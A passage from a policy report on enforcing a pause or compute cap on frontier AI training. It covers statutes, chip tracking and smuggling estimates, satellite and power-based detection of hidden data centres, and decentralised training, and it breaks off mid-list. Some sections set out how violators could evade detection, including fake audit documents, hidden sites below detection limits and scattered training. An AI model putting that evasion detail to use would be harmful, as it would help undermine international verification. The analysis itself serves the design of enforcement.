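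The Institute for Progress proposes delaying any slowdown until there is a clearer reason for one. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving customers, building applications, researching safety or protecting society against misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would draft guidelines.

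Agreeing on thresholds early makes sense, because people who expect no dangerous acceleration lose little by accepting a limit they think nobody will reach. But the proposal is weak as an enforcement plan, because crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources, and the institute does not ask the government or companies to commit to the guidelines in advance.

### How slow a statute would be

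A law requiring companies to stop at a stated threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Alaga and Schuett add that developers may lobby for weaker rules and that a regulator may face pressure not to enforce them.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is one of the federal bills now before Congress. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require developers to publish their procedures for managing risk, send the Commerce Department confidential risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A regulator would need this kind of information to run a pause, but reporting duties do not give it the power to order one.

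Passing a law would also leave much to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable one. It also criticizes a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so developers could release models before an understaffed CAISI had finished testing them. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and thinks managing a response to automated AI research would take considerably more.

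Such delays could use up most of the time available. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median estimates for that range from 2027 to 2030. If the earlier dates are right, a statute that took four years to become workable would come too late. Congress could shorten the delay by writing a simple compute cap into the law and leaving the regulator to write the harder definitions later.

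### When the firms are few and known

A cap near the frontier would apply to few organisations. The Institute for Progress names seven leading American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. Villasenor's point that such a list would be very hard to draw up has more force against a cap as low as the one in the Scher draft.

He also treated a whistleblower as a stroke of luck, but a large company would have to hide a forbidden run from its own engineers, and more than 1,300 employees in the industry have publicly asked for the means to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, though it would prefer to have auditors inside as well. The Institute for Progress thinks that domestic enforcement may need no new technology,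 only the threat of legal action. Neither claim has been properly tested, but both are plausible for a company with known offices and data centres, and executives whom a court can summon.

The lack of legal authority is a much stronger objection. Without a statute, companies can pause alone, which they have done only briefly, or together, which may be illegal. OpenAI argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. If Congress granted the authority, the government could probably hold seven known companies to a frontier cap. It is less certain how long the government would want to keep the cap, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted.

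## Counting and tracking AI chips

Even if every American company obeyed a cap, a government would not know what people elsewhere were doing with chips. To find out, it would have to learn how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where each new one goes. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) judges this considerably easier for chips not yet made than for chips already sold.

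### Who makes the chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory side by side on a base with fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Very few companies control the early steps in making these chips.

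| Step | Who controls it | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Machines shipped, and where they stand |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, which makes almost all of them | Wafers processed and working dies cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with CXMT and XMC starting up in China | Stacks sold to each customer |
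| Advanced packaging | TSMC, which has no rival at similar scale | Finished chips and rejects |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Asus and others | Serial numbers and buyers |

Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track all new production and, in the worst case, to halt it. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Tracking is weakest at the stage in the table's last row, because finished chips pass through many hands after they leave the packaging plant. The largest smuggling cases that investigators have uncovered began at this stage.

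### What a registry would record

In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They refuse transfers to anyone outside the scheme unless there is a special reason, and they stop production at any factory whose chips they cannot track. The record for each chip would need at least a serial number, model, owner and address, along with every resale, repair and disposal. Without that history, an owner could report a working chip as scrap and keep using it.

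In a summary of its verification work, MIRI recommends tracking chips more than data centres, since many data centres aren't used to train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Inspectors could start by visiting sites and counting the chips, which needs no new technology. Chips that report their own location might help later.

Inspectors could check the number of registered chips against sales of their parts. Each Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of memory, so if the memory makers sell eight million stacks for Blackwell chips, the packaging plant can make at most a million chips. If the plant registers only 900,000, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Packaging spoils some parts, so they would need to see the rejects too.

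Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, already makes rough estimates of chip production from outside the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. In a separate report on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI estimated from memory supplies that the company would make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. That closely matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. It is encouraging that outsiders could get this close without inspections, although an accurate total can't be used to locate individual chips.

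The Huawei report also contains the best evidence that chip parts escape export controls. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024. A treaty that took a year or two to come into force would give every country the same chance to stockpile. Barnett warns that governments may do this, so tracking has to start well before the ban.

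### The chips already sold

For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a census by Epoch AI. Epoch put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, but guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

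Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives for sales up to the end of 2025. The census therefore almost certainly measures computing power rather than the number of physical devices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which explains the census method, also notes that China's share leaves out smuggled chips. Since the census starts from the makers' sales, most of those are probably counted under "other" owners. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are, and Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the stock.

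A limit of a million hidden chips is also very loose. Matching the largest training runs known in late 2025 would take about 130,000 H100s for 90 days, or 11.7 million chip-days. A million chips could do that in 12 days. To make the same run take two years, inspectors would have to keep the number of hidden chips below about 16,000. That is less than 0.1% of the stock, and a census based on public records will not be nearly that accurate.

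Most of the untraced chips, however, probably belong to smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses that would declare them if the law required it. The figure of a million shows roughly how well outsiders can track chips without legal powers, since Epoch worked from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. A government could demand the sales records of Nvidia and its customers.

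Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In October 2026, Epoch estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

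The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole stock at the end of 2025. A registry of new chips started in January 2026 would therefore have covered more than half of the world's AI compute by the end of the year. The unregistered chips would shrink as a share of the total, but not in number.

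### What export controls have let through

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the largest test of chip tracking so far. Several researchers have estimated how many chips have reached China despite them.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
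| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the earliest of these estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), extrapolating from known cases. The analyst Aqib Zakaria then used the report's 2024 figure to project smuggling in 2025.

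Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, Epoch added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for claims that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

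The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators catch between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

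Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched for restricted chips by name and found far less. It identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought as part of larger contracts. C4ADS says these counts almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips named in the documents.

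### How smugglers got past the checks

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total in Epoch's list, and neither has been proven in court. In the larger, US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch puts these at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes an allegation that the group used fake documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. This matters more for a treaty, because an inspector who only counted boxes would miss the deception. Inspectors would have to match serial numbers and switch on a random sample of the machines.

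In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records listed only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. A registry would be designed to expose this sort of discrepancy.

American officials acted on it so slowly that a 90-day training run could have finished several times in the meantime. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025 and inspected the company in June 2025. The government announced a criminal investigation only in November 2026, without any charges. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that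 prosecutors were still seeking information from Nvidia, as a witness, in recent weeks.

Prosecutions have nevertheless become more common. The US government counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In Taiwan, prosecutors say a network got 74 servers to China before the coast guard seized another 56, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Taiwan has not yet adopted the American controls, so prosecutors have had to rely on other local laws. One of the accused, an Nvidia manager, faces charges of forgery and breach of trust.

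The rules still have gaps. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, but EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes an exception for firms headquartered in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation had just found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, a route the exception may leave open.

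### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can often rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). American rules generally allow such rentals, with limits on certain users and purposes.

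Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no caps on customers' remote access, even to the most advanced chips, and no sign that providers share rental figures with the US government. According to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*, President Trump acknowledges that his Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagree on how firmly to close off China's access to chips in other countries.

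Chip rental is a bigger problem for export controls than it would be for a moratorium. Export controls are meant to keep computing power from one country, so the customer's nationality matters, whereas a moratorium would forbid the training run no matter who ordered it. If the rented chips are in a registered data centre in a country that has joined, inspectors can check them like any others. A country that refused to join and rented chips to anyone would leave a serious gap in enforcement.

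### China's own chips

Chokepoints outside China cannot stop chip production inside it. Epoch expects the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, that figure is no more than 6%.

Memory is the main constraint. Only about 240,000 of those chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000, half of the total, use slower memory and are designed for the first stage of inference. The rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output by then. Under optimistic assumptions, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

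Lithography is the longer-lasting limit on Chinese chip production. American controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, and Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

These numbers are reassuring for an American official who worries about losing a race, but much less so for someone inspecting a pause, because absolute quantities matter to an inspector. The industry is so large that a few percent of its chips is still enough for a frontier training run. The last column below shows how long each stock of chips would take to complete a run the size of the largest known in late 2025, if someone gathered the whole stock in one place and the chips worked as well as H100s.

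| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | about 5 months |
| Servers in the Super Micro case | 141,000 | about 3 months |
| All chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (median) | 660,000 | about 18 days |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | about 13 days |

The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The times for Huawei's chips are too short, perhaps by a lot, because chips built for inference are poorly suited to training and Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers. Still, counting only the chips made by TSMC would miss enough Chinese computing power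 to break a pause. Inspectors would need access to SMIC, the Chinese memory makers and Huawei's packaging plants, and only Beijing can grant it.

### When the buyer's government cooperates

Export controls leave enforcement entirely to the seller's side. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, and in 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops there claiming to offer them. Transit countries had their own interests, and Malaysia did not say it was planning tighter rules on the flow of Nvidia chips until March 2025, after American pressure, Fortune (2025) reported. The controls also kept changing. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the stronger H200. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing,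 the Institute for Progress reports.

If China accepted a moratorium, it would have to outlaw unregistered chips and close those shops, and its police would be looking for the same chips as American investigators. The smuggling estimates are therefore weak evidence of how many chips would go undetected if both governments wanted the rules to work. They are better evidence of how many chips a government could hide if it signed and then cheated, because it could use the same brokers and front companies and protect them from arrest.

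Even if China complied honestly, it would struggle to count the chips smuggled into the country. Barnett points out that these chips may have no formal records, in which case investigators could not trace them through payments or shipping documents. Their owners would have to come forward, which would probably require an amnesty, and China would have to tell the United States how many chips had evaded US export controls.

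### How accessible computing power is

Villasenor's claim that computing power is readily accessible, unlike uranium, depends on how high the cap is set. The people in the Super Micro case allegedly needed $2.5 billion of servers, insiders at a major manufacturer and nearly two years to assemble the hardware for a frontier run. Almost nobody except a state or a very rich company could do that.

He is much closer to being right if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, as in the Scher draft. About 260 H100s would exceed that cap in 90 days, and one Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A registry could stop new chips from reaching that market, but it would not recover those already sold. Unless the owners declare them, inspectors will have to find the buildings that house them.

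## Finding undeclared data centres and scattered training

An AI data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and both its power supply and its cooling leave physical traces. Its operators also have to buy equipment, apply for permits and hire staff, which leaves records and witnesses. Investigators looking for undeclared chips can use both kinds of evidence, but smaller sites leave less of each.

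### How investigators search

Satellite images are the usual starting point, because investigators can take them without the other government's permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists them among the methods that governments could have ready within a year, since they can show data centres and power infrastructure under construction. But an image is unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and may not even distinguish a data centre from a factory, though the cooling equipment is the best clue.

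That equipment also gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) combines satellite images of a Google site in Nebraska with a model that links cooling equipment to power use, and also draws on regulatory filings and data on Google's chips. It estimates that the chips and other computing equipment draw 237 megawatts (MW), and that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s. Finding a site is harder. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch concedes that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

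Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. Chips that run day and night keep a data centre within a narrow temperature range, while most buildings warm up and cool down. In DataCentreNews UK, SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night and says a future fleet could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Drones and aircraft get closer and can photograph a building from the side, but a government can bar them from its airspace.

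Electricity records provide a separate check because a data centre's demand hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern, though, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. The records are most useful alongside images, since a building that looks like a plain warehouse but draws 10 MW all night is worth inspecting. Investigators need the utility's help to get the records, which won't include a site that generates its own power.

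*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers' documents could reveal a site that the chip records miss. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with the buildings they inspect, which could rule out hidden rooms containing a second cluster. Social media posts, interviews with staff, informants and conventional spying can also provide leads.

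Investigators can place sensors near a suspected underground site to help confirm that it is a data centre by picking up vibration from cooling equipment, but they can't search a whole country this way. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely but possible way to hide chips. They judged satellite images most useful during construction and maintenance.

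### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a site can be before these methods fail. They start from the principle that anything with enough computing power to break an agreement has to be under control, and divide enforcement into three problems:

1. **Preventing escape.** No monitored site breaks the rules.
2. **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip that could contribute to a violation goes to a monitored site.
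3. **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors find every existing site that is large enough to break the rules.

For each problem, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. Because thresholds will have to fall over time, a policy that works today may stop working later.

The first two problems become more expensive to solve as the threshold falls and more people are able to break the rules, but they remain solvable. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power, whether the site is small or large. Officials can also track new chips one by one, which a lower threshold doesn't prevent.

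Detection fails first because inspectors don't know in advance what they are looking for or where it is. As the threshold falls, the sites look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have more ordinary buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to preventing escape. They don't conclude that all researchers should switch to detection, since progress there may be harder.

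If chip tracking covers all new chips, inspectors only have to search for those that existed when the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs of a data centre fade at three sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chemical plants |
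| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | about 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has cooling towers despite needing only about 2,000 square metres of space. Just 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. There are also more candidates to check at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW.

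Joshua Clymer published the main test of satellite detection in 2025. His classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence for such an important number. The four missed sites drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one researcher working with public data. But the sample could only include data centres that somebody had already found, so it is weak evidence about sites whose owners hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,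 though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The limit is also measured in megawatts, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach the equivalent of 904,000 H100s in 2028 on 395 MW. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would have the computing power of about 23,000 H100s.

### What a hidden site could train

Whether a 10,000-chip blind spot matters depends almost entirely on the cap. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform

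10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the Scher draft, in about 2.3 days. To match the largest training runs known in late 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need about 3.2 years. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 6 hours | 23 days | 4 months |
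| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 64 years | 320 years |

If governments banned only training runs that go beyond the present frontier, failing to detect a 10,000-chip site at first would matter little, because investigators would have years to find it. They would need to be quick to find sites approaching 100,000 chips, which draw about 100 MW, ten times the level at which Clymer's classifier started missing sites. A well-concealed site of that size remains a worry because it could finish a banned run in four months. Perhaps a million chips are untraced, so the hardware for such a site could exist, but its owner would have to hide a very large building.

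A cap of 10^24 FLOP is far harder to police. To stop every violation, investigators would have to find sites of 100 chips within eight months, and from the outside such a site looks like an air-conditioned shipping container. Satellite and electricity searches cannot do this, so enforcement would have to rely on the chip registry, purchase records and informants.

Supporters of the low cap reasonably reply that its safety margin also gives investigators more time. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP, they would have eight months to find the 10,000-chip site, and years to find anything smaller. On this view, small violations are tolerable as long as nobody gets from 10^24 to 10^26 unnoticed. That works only while the margin lasts, and improvements in training methods reduce it.

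### Training across many small sites

All of this assumes that a violator keeps the chips in one place. If ten sites of 1,000 chips could work together as well as one site of 10,000, investigators would have to find much smaller buildings even to enforce a high cap.

Until recently, slow connections made it impractical to train a model across scattered sites. Chips that train a model together have to update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Inside a data centre, these updates travel over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Over the internet, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for updates.

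Low-communication methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, get round this by letting each site work alone for longer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, average the changes, and start the next round from the same updated model.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups that might use these methods: large companies that link several of their own data centres, and volunteers who pool chips over the internet. The companies' data centres would be large enough for satellites to detect easily. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a feasible run across a dozen sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total, an average of over 800 MW per site.

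The pooled projects have been much smaller, but they are improving. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest so far, in which participants trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They compressed the data in each exchange more than 146-fold. The model scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while two earlier models trained over the internet scored 33% and 24%, the latter no better than guessing. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%.

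So scattered training can produce a model about as good as a data-centre model from 2023. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the cap in the Scher draft and a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs known in late 2025. It was also public, and anyone with suitable hardware could join, including an inspector, so it provides little evidence about whether a group could do the same in secret.

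Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year. It finds such training technically feasible at frontier scale but considers it unlikely that decentralised projects will gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. That forecast compares them with a frontier that keeps moving, whereas a cap would hold the frontier still and make it easier to reach. At 20-fold a year, a project that started from Covenant-72B's size in March 2026 would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over two years. Growth that fast rarely lasts once projects become expensive, and a ban would deprive them of open recruitment and easy access to chips. But the forecast ends in 2030, so it offers little reassurance about a ten-year pause.

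### What scattering costs

Training a model across scattered sites either leaves chips idle or makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this trade-off on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, trained by eight workers over slow links. The chips were busy only 36% of the time when the workers synchronised every 100 steps, and 85% when they synchronised every 1,000. But synchronising less often raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 19 to 28. The paper also tests ways to reduce this trade-off.

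The losses grow with the number of sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates them with a simulator built from published experiments. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart because they learned from different data. The average of many such copies is worse than the model a single training run would have produced. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so their owner trains a small one on far more data than is efficient.

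When Rahman's factors are multiplied together, the scattered chips in his cheapest scenario for reaching 10^24 FLOP do about 78% as much useful work as the same chips would in one well-run data centre. At 10^26 FLOP, they do about 8% as much. He considers this measure too harsh on models trained on moderately more data than is optimal, as developers often do on purpose, but the drop is too large for that to explain fully.

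Rahman estimated how much training compute a determined developer could use in two years with only sites below the Scher draft's registration limit of 16 H100s. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. These results support the claim that a small company could afford to break the Scher draft's cap. They don't quite support his broader conclusion that scattered training could pass every existing or proposed threshold, because his largest run is a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training.

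The higher figures depend on heavy extrapolation. The simulator's efficiency estimates come mainly from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies. He is confident that scattered training can cross the lower thresholds but much less sure of the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP. He has revised the simulator to match the results of Covenant-72B, which did better than several of his original assumptions.

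### Catching a scattered operation

The Scher draft's definition of a cluster already covers scattered chips that work on one job, so the difficulty is finding them. Rahman rated six countermeasures:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
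| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

He recommends the first four. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but acknowledges that a competent adversary might evade detection. Rahman is more pessimistic, because providers can't read encrypted traffic and the amounts of data involved wouldn't stand out.

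The registry is valuable because scattering training across sites wastes computing power. A violator who avoids using one large building needs more chips in total, and has to acquire all of them without being detected through the registry. However, the "high" rating assumes chips that can prove their location, which current chips can't do.

The Scher draft's memory limit came out of this research. The first version counted only computing power, which left a gap for chips with a lot of memory and modest speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) set the limit at 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered site. Sites that small can't hold a large model, so a violator would need about five times as many of them to train a model of the same quality. The extra sites probably matter more than the added cost. MIRI said in April that the change would nearly double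 the cost of a secret frontier-scale run, while Rahman's paper a month later put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Training scattered across hundreds or thousands of sites needs a substantial workforce to install and repair the equipment, while a single secure building might need only a small team. Any of these workers could report the training. Rahman wants to reward people who report illegal training runs through a scheme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules.

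Purchases could also give away a scattered training run. Rahman estimates that the hardware for one the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, would cost about $441 million. Investigators could audit suspicious chip purchases in the same way that banks and tax authorities already look for people who split large payments to avoid reporting rules. Equipment and records found at one site might also help investigators locate the others. Inspectors would do better to visit several suspected sites at once, because some recent training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

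MIRI concludes that these measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That is plausible for a company attempting a large run in a country that enforces the rules, but much less so for a run just above 10^24 FLOP, which would need so few sites, people and purchases that most of these weaknesses would hardly apply.

Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes the most sweeping objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises his argument that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if scattered training keeps scaling. Mueller's argument is strong against any plan to police networks but weaker against a plan to police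 chips, because scattered training still needs specialised hardware, and more of it than training in a single data centre would.

Even so, Rahman rates no measure above medium against a state. A government could recruit staff who are unlikely to talk to foreigners, and it controls the police, the utilities and the financial records that investigators would otherwise use. Barnett adds that states may have large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them. In that case even an honest government would struggle to prove it was complying. He thinks satellite images, power analysis and supply records might partly make up for missing inspections. Rival governments would then be relying on methods that work only for large sites.

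## Checking what declared chips are doing

Once a data centre is registered, inspectors still have to determine whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The host, however, wants to keep model weights, customers' data and military work hidden from them.

Inspectors would have less to check under a moratorium than under most other AI rules. With a compute cap, they only have to confirm that no training run exceeded the limit, not test what a model can do.

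### Snapshots, samples and re-runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a procedure that relies on records from the chips themselves (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind). It has five steps:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip stores a hash, a short code calculated from the copy, which would no longer match if the owner altered the copy.
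2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights from regular intervals.
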